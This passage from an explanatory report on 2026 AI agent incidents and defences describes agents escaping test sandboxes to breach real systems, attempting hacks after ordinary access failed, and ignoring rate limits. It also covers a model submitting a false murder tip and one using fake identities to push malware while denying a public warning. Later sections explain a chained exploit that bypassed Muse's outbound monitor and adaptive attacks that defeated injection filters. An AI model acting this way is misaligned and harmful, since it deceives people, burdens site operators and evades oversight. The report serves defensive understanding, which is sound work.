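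To confirm that an instruction had spread by itself, researchers would need to find the same text in what one agent read, in what it then wrote and in what the next agent read, and to trace it through several agents this way. Meta is unusually well placed to look for such chains because it owns Moltbook and runs the computers on which Muse agents work.

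## Harm to sites from agents that nobody has hijacked

Every attack described so far starts with somebody who plants text or publishes a malicious skill. In 2026, agents also flooded, probed and broke into other people's sites with no attacker involved. The largest cases came from agents that AI companies were training or testing, not from consumer products such as Dots or Muse. The known cases from personal agents are fewer and smaller but have some of the same causes.

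### Agents looking up facts

On 24 May 2026, AI agents began posting lists of links on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI had given them research questions to answer from the web, apparently with a time limit, and they used the wiki to share answers. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began removing them. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, more than one a minute. They stopped on 22 June, except for a short burst at the start of July. These dates come from an investigation by Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers, as reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) gives a total of 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months, but the dated edits to this wiki span less than six weeks.

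The harm was mainly the moderator's lost time. Other small sites had the same trouble, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal sites of Polish technology workers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, this was not hacking and in some respects resembled spam. That describes the posts fairly, but for someone who runs a small site alone, the number of edits matters more than their content. Larger operators can investigate for themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records and found edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of queries to its Wikidata service, as Willison reports.

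Between 13 April and 19 June, agents also made more than 16,000 scans of UNCTADstat, the statistics site of the UN Conference on Trade and Development. *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes the findings of Rowan Howard-Jones, an engineer who considers it highly likely that OpenAI ran these agents. All the data was public, and about 240 scans a day is a light load for a large site. The complaint is that the agents kept sending requests even though the site's traffic limit caught 82 of them. Howard-Jones did not call this hacking, but compared the agents to somebody who "won't take 'no' for an answer".

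The load was much heavier at the US Department of Education, whose site of civil rights data from schools received more than 200,000 requests from agents on 17 June. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, published by the non-profit research lab Transluce, matched the requests to a question in a public Google benchmark. The question was which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to pupils reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. Answering it takes only eight figures, two for each state, so many agents were probably attempting the same question. The agents also made one crude hacking attempt, which failed. The department told reporters that it had seen no effect on its services.

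Transluce had already found three other failed attempts from May and June. The targets were the statistics site Data USA, the University of New Mexico's digital library and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). The agents were working on tasks unrelated to security, and tried to hack the sites after ordinary ways of getting the data had failed. The researchers link two of the three attempts to agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own. Their records are incomplete, so they can't rule out successful attempts elsewhere.

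On 23 September, the day that report came out, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had tried to break into four government websites and had got into one. *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the agents also wrote files to an internal server of the national health system, apparently during a test of how well they could find information. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) identifies the system as Medicare, Australia's public health programme, and reports that the agents reached non-public information. OpenAI had known since mid-August but said nothing publicly until after Albanese's announcement. It apologised to the Australian government on 28 September.

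The longest list of affected sites comes from Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up. It names 55 sites whose data the agents accessed between March and 20 September, including the FBI's crime data explorer, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data was public. The list is weaker evidence than Transluce's, because Asymmetric had started its investigation only days earlier and gave little detail about how it reached its conclusions. No outside expert had confirmed them when Smalley wrote. But Asymmetric found the same activity at the UN and Australian sites as the other investigators, so at least part of the list is probably right.

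OpenAI attributes the activity to training and evaluation. In SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), its chief executive describes an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents used the internet during both. The company says that most of the activity it has examined was routine research, such as reading public pages, and that it has contacted dozens of affected organisations. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* quotes the company telling Reuters in September that it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". By then, OpenAI had known about the Australian intrusion for several weeks. The statement may still be accurate, since the Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents, but readers could not have learned from it that agents had entered a government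 health system.

### Agents that left a hacking test

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, which began as a test of hacking ability. The agents escaped from their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's solutions. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. Redwood Research, whose staff helped METR investigate, counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged during the intrusion. The investigators could see only part of what happened. Fortune reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review, limited it to roughly the week of the breach and gave them a few days at its offices.

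The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations over six of those runs. In the worst case, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers before an automated scanner had it removed about an hour later. One of the computers belonged to a security company, and the package sent some of its credentials back to Claude. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

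The testing company Irregular built the environments for all four, and it also ran tests in which models from OpenAI, Google and Meta reached real companies. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped each time once it worked out that the company was real. Google knew this in July but disclosed it only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google told the newspaper that the intrusions had done no harm and didn't warrant an announcement.

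The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in its tests. Between 25 and 28 July, the agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most as part of one sustained effort. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise, and used false identities to press the maintainers to accept the code. An outsider spotted the malware and warned the project publicly. The institute knows of no lasting harm, but strangers had to spend time defending a project unrelated to the test.

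About 8% of the institute's runs went beyond their limits, compared with 0.004% of Anthropic's. Much of the gap is probably because the institute's agents all had internet access, which Anthropic's models normally shouldn't have had. Neither figure shows how often agents in general go beyond their limits.

### False information in real forms

Anthropic's next disclosure, on 9 October, included a case that did not involve hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a message that claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

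The model had broken none of its explicit rules. They forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", Anthropic said, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The task itself made a false tip likely, because the obvious way to use a tip form is to send a tip, and the model had no real tip to send.

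The police had flagged the message as spam and never passed it on to investigators. A false tip with a name and a plausible detail might have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. In Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police said that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". They also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

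The same disclosure describes agents that exploited flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data. Agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This protects sites from Anthropic's tests, but customers can still send the same models to any form on the web.

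### Agents working for individual owners

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. The agent then published an article on its own website attacking Shambaugh by name. He responded publicly within days. Maintainers expect arguments on a project's own pages, where they can close a discussion, but Shambaugh had no such control over the agent's website.

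Jack Luo's agent caused a less visible harm when it joined the dating site MoltMatch without being asked, while exploring what it could do. Luo found the profile and could object to it, but the people whose profiles the agent was screening may never have known that no human had decided to look at them.

In September, the security company Malwarebytes reported a third case, in which Muse had sent a marketplace buyer to a seller's home. The case became public within about three weeks of Muse's launch. Sending a stranger to someone's home is more serious than making an unwanted edit, and the marketplace might see nothing unusual in its records, because buyers often collect goods in person.

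These reports show that personal agents can cause trouble while running errands, not only during training runs or hacking tests. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because none includes a count of the errands that went well.

### How long the harm went unnoticed

The time between an agent's first action and a public account of it ranged from a week to more than five months.

| Case | Began | Who noticed | Public account |
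|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 July | Hugging Face | 16 July (7 days) |
| Open-source project in the UK test | 25 July at the earliest | A member of the public | 4 August (10 days) |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | Police, as spam | 9 October (83 days) |
| Australian government sites | About 20 June | OpenAI knew by mid-August | 23 September (about 95 days) |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Outside researchers | 25 September (100 days) |
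| German wiki | 24 May | A moderator, after 9 days | 4 September (103 days) |
| UN statistics site | 13 April | An outside researcher | 26 September (166 days) |

The start date for Australia is that of the hacking attempt Transluce found, which probably belongs to the same activity.

The two incidents discovered fastest were an attack on a company with its own security team and malicious code in a project where anyone could read it. Quieter activity took about three months or longer to discover. Several of these cases became public in September because outside researchers started looking for them then, using traces that agents had left on public services. Harm that left no such trace may still be unknown.

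The wiki's moderator and the Philadelphia police both noticed a problem early, but they took it for ordinary spam and couldn't tell from the edits or tips which company to complain to. OpenAI and Anthropic had records that could have identified the company, but they had not yet searched them or had not yet told the people affected.

### Why agents cause harm without an attacker

One likely cause is the way companies train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. If the program checks only the final answer, training does not discourage an agent from harming a site along the way. Willison suspects this explains the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI's timeline mentions a training run and a reward signal. Developers also add much of a model's restraint late in training, so an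 unfinished model may have little of it. Willison offers this as an informed guess and admits to knowing little about how such training works in practice.

Penalising bad behaviour helps only if the trainer can detect it. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and probing a site's defences raises the chance of a correct answer by *r*. The trainer detects the probing with probability *d* and then subtracts a penalty *k*. Probing still pays, on average, whenever

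*r* > *dk*

If probing adds five percentage points to the chance of success and the trainer notices it 1% of the time, the penalty must exceed five times the reward for a correct answer to discourage it. Companies that took months to find these incidents probably detected very little of the behaviour during training.

The lookup agents' record would fit this explanation. Cable and colleagues found simple lookups in November 2025, ways around access limits by March and hacking attempts by May. They caution that this pattern doesn't prove the agents learned the behaviour in training, and they are less confident that the November activity came from the same agents.

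Impossible tasks make matters worse, because an agent that can't succeed by permitted means has only forbidden ones left to try. The first message on the board that OpenAI's agents used during the Hugging Face breach was a request for help with an impossible task. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, described a more extreme case in a report on attempted exploits against its own website. *Where the check lives* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent called Foma, summarises that report. Forty agents were given an impossible task and told never to stop or conclude that it was impossible. In three hours, they made 36,411 calls to a decoy service, about 900 each. They also impersonated staff and attempted one exploit. Their orders explain much of this behaviour, so the case is little evidence of how agents behave by default, but it does show how much traffic a few dozen agents can produce when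 nobody has told them when to give up.

A third explanation is that the agents didn't know they were dealing with real organisations. This fits Anthropic's hacking tests well. Anthropic explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that its engineers had given a fictional target a name that happened to match a real domain. In a handful of runs, models tried to enter the real site, although their instructions also gave the correct addresses inside the simulation. Some models stopped when they recognised the error. One had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into a company's application before it realised that it was in an account with "no connection to the capture-the-flag challenge", the hacking exercise it was meant to solve. Axios' *Anthropic's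 models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) takes this as a sign that the models were focused on their assigned tests and had no aims of their own.

The UK case is less clear, because the institute's paper on the incident, quoted by Willison, says it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. But the agent did not stop when an outsider publicly warned that the code was malware. It denied the claim, then used a second account to post a supposedly independent review in its own support.

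A mistaken belief that they were in a simulation can't easily explain what the agents did in the lookup cases, because they had gone to the UN and the Department of Education for real figures and needed those sites to be genuine. They lacked a reason to treat a site's refusal as final. A human visitor understands from a traffic limit that the operator wants fewer requests, but an agent rewarded for finding the answer may treat the limit as a technical obstacle, like a broken link.

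The police tip has a simpler cause. Anthropic's list of prohibited actions for the model did not include sending a false statement through a form. A longer list would help with known problems, but nobody can list every way an agent might deceive or burden people outside its task. A general rule against doing so would cover more cases, though the model would have to judge when it applies.

### What carries over to consumer agents

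The break-ins are the least likely part to recur in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that Anthropic's models and those in the UK tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with released models. Their task was also to break into something. An owner who asks Muse or a Dot to compare hotels doesn't give it that goal or a false story about a simulation.

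The volume of requests in OpenAI's cases also depended on conditions that consumer agents seldom share. A company can give thousands of agents the same question, whereas owners give their agents varied tasks that lead to many different sites. But when a popular concert goes on sale, thousands of owners may give their agents the same task within a minute, even if different companies run those agents.

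The other problems could also arise outside the laboratory. The model in a consumer agent has been through the same kinds of training, and later safety training has to remove or suppress any bad habits it acquired there. Outsiders can't yet tell how completely it does this. OpenAI's lookup agents weren't trying to hack anything when they started, and a customer might well ask an agent to find an obscure figure on an official website.

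The Philadelphia case is closer still, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is available to customers and was browsing ordinary pages. Form filling is also one of the main things people want from a personal agent. If an owner asks for a refund without supplying all the details, the agent will be missing information in the same way and may make it up.

Owners also unintentionally set impossible tasks, such as booking a table at a restaurant that is full for months. An always-on agent can try again at every scheduled wake-up, which at OpenClaw's default interval of 30 minutes would mean 1,440 attempts in 30 days. Most of these would be harmless, but on any of them the agent might try something the restaurant would not allow, such as booking under a second name.

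Consumer agents could in one respect do more damage than the agents in these tests. Haiku 4.5 was told not to log in or spend money, but a personal agent is useful largely because it can do both. If it sent a shop a false statement, the message would come from a known customer's account, so a spam filter like the one that caught the police tip would be less likely to stop it. It could also commit its owner to a purchase or a meeting with a stranger.

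Such harm may also be harder to discover. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had them all. Meta and OpenAI could look for similar patterns among Muse agents and Dots, subject to the privacy of the agents' owners, but nobody holds the records of all OpenClaw agents. If an OpenClaw agent pesters a small site every half hour, the agent's owner may see only a message that the task is still in progress, and the site's operator may be the only person who notices anything wrong.

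## How platforms contain their agents and what that does for other sites

When an agent sends a site unwanted requests every half hour, the site can react only after they arrive. The agent's platform could stop them sooner, because its software carries out every tool call. But platforms have designed most of their controls to keep a hijacked agent from harming its own owner, and these controls protect other sites only in some cases.

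### The parts of Muse's design

According to the security account Meta published when it launched Muse, each owner's cloud computer is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that can share hardware with others without sharing files with them. An attacker who takes over one owner's machine should therefore be unable to reach anyone else's.

Sheasha describes this machine as "two isolated security domains on one box". One domain, which Meta calls the runtime cell, contains the agent, its tools and the owner's files. The cell has its own file system and network connection, and the operating system blocks programs inside it from making some requests that programs outside could make. Even a program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. Meta expects the cell to handle text from strangers, so it keeps the security services in the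 other domain.

One of these services stores the passwords and access keys for the owner's connected accounts and gives the agent only stand-ins, which the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) calls "surrogate tokens". Because the agent never has the passwords, a planted instruction can't make it reveal them, but the instruction can still make it use the accounts, which is the confused deputy problem David C describes.

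Another service runs classifiers and other models that check the inputs and outputs of the agent's main model for planted instructions and other threats. Meta also trained the main model to be aware of these attacks, but it has reason not to rely on training alone. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that Muse Spark, the model behind the Meta AI assistant, was susceptible to prompt injection by attackers who adapt their methods.

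The last part is Sentinel, which checks traffic leaving the machine. According to SiliconANGLE, it looks for an existing policy that allows the action and asks the owner if there isn't one. If the review in the Lisbon example made the agent try to email the owner's passport details to a stranger, Sentinel should hold the email until the owner decided, unless a policy already allowed it. Sheasha writes that the agent can't override Sentinel.

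Meta also pays outsiders to find faults. On launch day, it opened its previously private bug bounty to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000. It pays up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

### What one web page could reach

On 20 November 2026, the security company NebuSec published a laboratory test in which a single malicious page got through most of these protections. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the page could alter a user's conversations and the agent's memories and copy them to an outside server, without any request for approval. The researchers then extended the attack until they controlled the whole virtual machine, including the credential store and Sentinel.

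*Meta Muse* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, explains that the attack combined three weaknesses. One was in the agent's built-in browser, one in the way Sentinel classified some outgoing traffic, and one in the operating system that isolated the cell. The first two were enough to take chats and memories, and the third gave access to the credential store. The attack started with a software flaw and didn't depend on manipulating the model, so better resistance to planted instructions would not have stopped it.

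NebuSec says Muse's team fixed all the weaknesses before publication. Meta has not publicly confirmed the fixes or commented on the research. The test was not an attack on real users, but The Hacker News points out that NebuSec didn't say in its account whether anyone's data was accessed before the fixes.

NebuSec also says that each control worked as designed, which is hard to reconcile with a flaw in Sentinel that let private chats out. But the point about the design as a whole is fair, because the researchers defeated the layers one at a time and no layer made up for the failure of another.

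Adding layers helps most when they fail independently. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1%. Muse's layers were not independent, because the wall around the cell also protected Sentinel and the credential store. Once the researchers broke through that wall, they could send traffic without Sentinel checking it. KIberblick suggests putting the check on outgoing traffic outside the machine, where it is harder to bypass, and storing only credentials that expire quickly and carry few rights.

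The virtual machine kept the researchers from reaching other users' machines or the server underneath, but this boundary has had problems too. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) says that in September an outside researcher used the bug bounty to report a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine.

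NebuSec's researchers had to find three weaknesses and combine them, which is far beyond someone who can only type an instruction into a hotel review. Their result is therefore a poor argument against layers. It does show that a skilled team can combine weaknesses this way, and that you can tell little about an agent's safety from the number of layers.

### Dots and OpenClaw 2.0

Dots have many of the same protections. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each agent, secure sign-ins, and Custom Rules that let owners set preferences for what a Dot may do. OpenAI also runs a separate check before a Dot acts. Such a check can block an action even when a planted instruction has led the main model to attempt it. But if the check is itself a language model reading the same text, the instruction may influence it too.

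Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which goes through OpenAI's help pages, describes two ways to sign in without exposing the password to the model. An owner who uses 1Password can pick the saved login there, check the site's address and approve the login. An owner can also type the password into the sign-in form ChatGPT provides. A password pasted into the conversation doesn't get this protection.

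The owner approves a login once, and the Dot stays signed in until the site ends the session. A Dot that signs in to a shop on Monday to check a delivery may still be signed in on Friday, when it reads a planted instruction elsewhere. The owner can sign it out earlier by clearing the cloud browser's cookies, but has to think to do it.

Owners can also decide which sites a Dot may open. With the "Always ask" setting, a Dot needs permission for each new site. OpenAI does not recommend the "Always allow" setting. OpenAI designed Dots to ask before making a payment or a booking. For the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, the owner has to take over.

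OpenClaw leaves much more to its owners. Its documentation describes the sandbox as optional, and it is still off by default in version 2.0. When it is off, the agent's tools run directly on the owner's computer, with whatever access the owner has given them. Turning it on moves the tools into a container, but the gateway that handles messages stays outside.

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default because many people install the agent to work with the files and programs they already have, and a sandbox gets in the way. But the inexperienced people who can now install version 2.0 are the least likely to know that they should turn it on. A sandbox would limit the damage the agent could do to their own computers, though it would do little to protect a forum where the agent posts through its owner's account.

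### Approval prompts and their limits

All these designs depend at some point on a person saying yes or no. Claude Code used to request permission at each turn, and Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

Most requests from a coding agent are probably reasonable, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove that owners are careless. But if owners stopped reading the requests, the protection would be weak, because they would refuse a harmful request only as often as any other, about one time in 14.

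Anthropic has since automated the safer approvals so that people see fewer requests. This may help them pay attention to the rest, but the automatic system will sometimes approve something it shouldn't. Anthropic therefore also limits what the agent can do, whoever approves it.

An approval prompt helps only if the agent can't get around it. Notebookcheck reports that an attack defeated the mode in which Claude asks before acting in a browser. Stav Cohen, who leads AI security research at Zenity, advises owners to assume that someone will hijack the agent and to take away any access it doesn't need.

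More permission prompts also defeat the purpose of an always-on agent. If a Dot finds a flat at 3 a.m. but needs permission to send an enquiry, the flat may be gone before the Dot's owner wakes. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026), Microsoft describes this problem with an agent that looks after cloud services. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials preserved its autonomy but increased the risk. Microsoft responded by moving control out of the model and into the software around it.

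The control also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Microsoft warns that a control the agent can reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed". Sentinel met this condition until NebuSec's researchers broke out of the cell.

### Permissions fixed outside the model

Some researchers have gone further and designed agents in which outside text can't determine the next action. The best known is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models, one that can use tools and one that reads untrusted text.

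In the Lisbon errand, the first model would receive only the owner's request. It would write a short program to open these hotels' pages, extract the prices, discard any above €150, choose the best hotel and book it. The second model would read the pages and fill in the names and prices, but it could not call any tools. Ordinary software would then run the program. If a review contained an instruction to cancel another booking, the attack would fail because the program has no step for cancelling and text in a review can't add one.

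Even when the models are separated, a planted instruction could change a value that the program uses. Suppose the owner asks the agent to send a document to Bob at the address in some meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with another, and the program will send the document there without any change to its steps. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and the people who may receive it. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against a security policy. The policy could stop the email because the address came from notes that an outsider can edit, or because the recipient has no right to the document.

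CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection. The loss is modest; the larger difficulties are that somebody has to write the policies and that strict policies lead to more requests for approval.

Open-ended errands are also difficult with this design. In the flat search, one landlord wants enquiries by email and another through a form. The first model has to write the program before the agent has read the listings, so the agent will be unable to continue unless the program covers both. A false price can still mislead the agent, as it can on any platform that separates reading from acting.

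CapScope (2026) also sets permissions outside the model. In tests, 3 of 75 attacks (4%) succeeded against it, compared with 46 of 75 (61%) against a conventional blocklist, which forbids listed actions and allows all others. The sample is small. If the attacks were a random selection, the true success rate against CapScope could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%, still far below the blocklist's 61%.

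CapScope took about twice as long to run. That would be a serious drawback for a chatbot, because a person is waiting for the answer. An always-on agent that checks listings overnight could take four minutes instead of two without its owner noticing, although the platform might have to pay for the extra computing.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

Filters are cheaper and don't restrict what the agent can do, and filter developers have often reported very low attack success rates. Many of those figures came from tests on fixed sets of attacks. A real attacker can test a filter and keep changing the text until it gets through.

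In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, including filters, special prompts and retrained models. They adapted their attacks to each defence. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero. Human testers in a competition with more than 500 participants also defeated the defences.

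Filters are still useful despite these results. The researchers could try many times against a known defence, whereas someone who plants an instruction on a web page may never learn whether any agent read it. But a low attack success rate on a fixed test set is weak evidence that a filter will stop a determined attacker.

Fixed permissions should hold up better against attacks, because they don't depend on recognising an attack by its wording. An attacker who rewrites a review a thousand times still can't add a cancellation to CaMeL's program. The attacker has to find a gap in the policy or a flaw in the software that enforces it. NebuSec's test shows that such flaws exist. Developers can usually fix them once they're known, which isn't true of a model's tendency to confuse data with instructions.

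### Whom each control protects

Most of these controls have one main beneficiary, and it is seldom the site that receives the agent's requests.

| Control | Whom it mainly protects | What it does for other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Separate virtual machine | Other owners and the platform | Little while the agent browses normally |
| Isolated cell or sandbox | The owner's credentials and computer | Makes it harder for an attacker to use the machine against them |
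| Hidden passwords | The owner's accounts | Little, because the agent can still act while signed in |
| Classifiers and filters | The owner | Stop some actions by hijacked agents |
| Check on outgoing traffic | The owner's data and money | Can stop an action if no policy allows it |
| Approval of payments and bookings | The owner's money and plans | Stops bookings the owner doesn't want |
| Permission for each new site | The owner's data | Limits which sites the agent visits, but not how often |
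| Fixed program, as in CaMeL | The owner | Stops actions that planted text would add |

Several of these controls help other sites when an attacker is involved. If a filter removes an instruction that would have made an agent cancel a hotel booking, the hotel benefits as much as the guest. CaMeL gives stronger protection. But with either one, the agent can still do whatever its owner's request seems to call for, including harm that needs no attacker.

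Very restrictive settings protect other sites as well as users. *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) describes a setting that switches off live browsing, agent mode and deep research so that attackers can't use them to steal data. This also keeps ChatGPT from disrupting other people's sites, but it removes most of what people want from an always-on agent.

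### Posts, scans and bookings

If most controls protect the owner's data and money, an action that threatens neither should get past them easily. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is good evidence of this, since it broke none of the model's explicit rules, which mostly concerned accounts, personal data and purchases.

An unwanted forum post would probably get through in the same way. Suppose an owner approves a Dot's sign-in to a gardening forum and asks it to find out why their tomatoes are dying. The Dot posts the question in ten discussions and, after a few days without a clear answer, posts it in all ten again, leaving the moderator with 20 posts to clear up. The posts don't expose the owner's private data or involve a payment. Custom Rules could require approval for every post, but an owner who wants an answer may not see a reason to add that rule.

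Scans are even harder for these controls to catch. The agents that visited the UN's statistics site were reading public data, and each request looked like an ordinary visit. A rule requiring permission for each new site would have prompted each owner once, at the start, and most would have said yes. Sentinel also runs inside each owner's machine, so if 10,000 Muse agents each visited a site every hour, no single copy of Sentinel would process more than one visit an hour.

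Bookings fit the claim less well, because Dots are supposed to ask before making one. An owner could therefore refuse an unwanted reservation for a €400 room. Mathrubhumi reports that Muse has a similar safeguard for purchases and emails. These prompts should prevent many mistakes that would waste a hotel's or restaurant's time.

But the owner approves actions based on their own interests. Someone planning a birthday dinner might approve tables at three restaurants, intending to cancel two later. All three bookings would be genuine, and two restaurants could end up with an empty table. An agent makes multiple bookings easier than telephoning each restaurant, and the approval prompt does nothing to discourage them.

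Safeguards against hacking are the clearest exception to the claim. The companies build them into released models largely to protect other people's systems, and the safeguards apply even when an agent's owner wants it to break in. They don't cover ordinary requests sent too often, or forms the agent fills in with invented details.

The claim is therefore right about most posts and scans, but only partly right about bookings. Platforms could narrow the gap with the same kind of control they already use for owners. Meta and OpenAI could count their agents' visits to each site across all owners and set a common limit. Their software, rather than the model, could also stop an agent when a site reports too many requests from it. OpenClaw could include this second rule in its code, but any owner could remove it, and nobody could count the visits of all OpenClaw agents.

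## How a site can recognise agents and limit what they may do

Meta and OpenAI could cap how often their agents visit a site, but the site can also set its own limits. It can refuse requests, slow them down or ask the customer to confirm. A site can limit only agents if it can recognise them, which is often impossible, so several of the most useful limits apply to every visitor.

### What a site can see

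Every web request comes from a network address and usually includes a user agent string, a line of text that the visitor's software sends to identify itself. Over several requests, the site can also observe behaviour, such as how fast the visitor moves between pages. If the visitor signs in, the site can compare all this with the account's history.

None of these clues is reliable alone. Any program can copy another program's user agent string. IP addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies share them among customers and reassign them, so a list of trusted addresses soon goes out of date (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*).

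Even an honest visitor can be hard to identify. *A Scanner Named ARWP* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a program that made 56 requests to the author's site from eight addresses and gave its name as "arwp-scanner/0.1". An automated log report listed it as a likely probe for WordPress, which the site doesn't use, but the name belonged to an open-source project that checks how ready a site is for agents. The addresses belonged to Microsoft, which proved little because attackers rent computers from Microsoft too. A list published by GitHub showed that somebody had run the scan on GitHub's machines, but not who.

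Behaviour is also a poor guide, because an agent on a cloud computer can fail behavioural checks while doing exactly what a real customer asked. *Why web authentication breaks for AI agents*, by Gradient, an investor in companies that build agents, lists common security checks that assume a human visitor. Some score mouse movements and typing rhythm. Another, called "impossible travel", flags an account that signs in from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time between sign-ins.

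Account history is more useful because a site can act on it without knowing whether a person or an agent is clicking. If a guest who books three rooms a year makes 40 reservations in an hour, the hotel has a reason to step in.

Moltbook, the forum for agents, has the opposite problem of keeping humans out. Since February 2026, it has set a lobster-themed maths puzzle in garbled text whenever an account submits a post. A language model can solve it within the time limit, while a person would struggle to unless they used a model. Ordinary CAPTCHAs, which are meant to stop bots, have a similar weakness, since an agent can ask its owner to solve one. Passing either test is therefore weak evidence of who is directing the account.

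Cloudflare, a company that delivers and filters traffic for many websites, thinks sites should worry less about whether a visitor is a bot or a human. "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans," it writes, and a site needs to know what a visitor is trying to do. This is sensible advice for a shop, which wants to stop fraud whoever commits it. It is less useful to a site that depends on advertising, because even a well-behaved agent doesn't look at the adverts.

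### Why robots.txt is only a request

Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Well-behaved programs follow it, but the server will still send those pages to a program that ignores the file.

hrbrmstr's visitor fetched robots.txt before anything else and continued because the rules allowed it. Others are less careful. Khodayari and colleagues cite earlier research showing that web agents built on language models do not consistently respect these rules. A site that publishes the file therefore can't count on agents to obey it, whatever weight a court might later give it.

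The rules also identify visitors by name, so a site can't use them to single out an agent that doesn't give one. Sites wrote most of these files for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, so a company whose agent opens one page for one owner can argue that this is closer to the owner visiting the page.

### Agents in the owner's own browser

Agents are hardest to recognise when they work inside the browser their owner already uses. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) explains that a site may then receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals as it would from the person. The agent also uses the owner's home IP address and existing sign-in.

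Software may sometimes detect from timing or mouse movements that a program is in control, but it can't reliably determine whether the owner authorised the action. Loosemore advises treating a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, but not that a human pressed the button. Agents on cloud computers, such as Muse and Dots, are easier to deal with because their companies can choose to identify them.

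### How a signed request works

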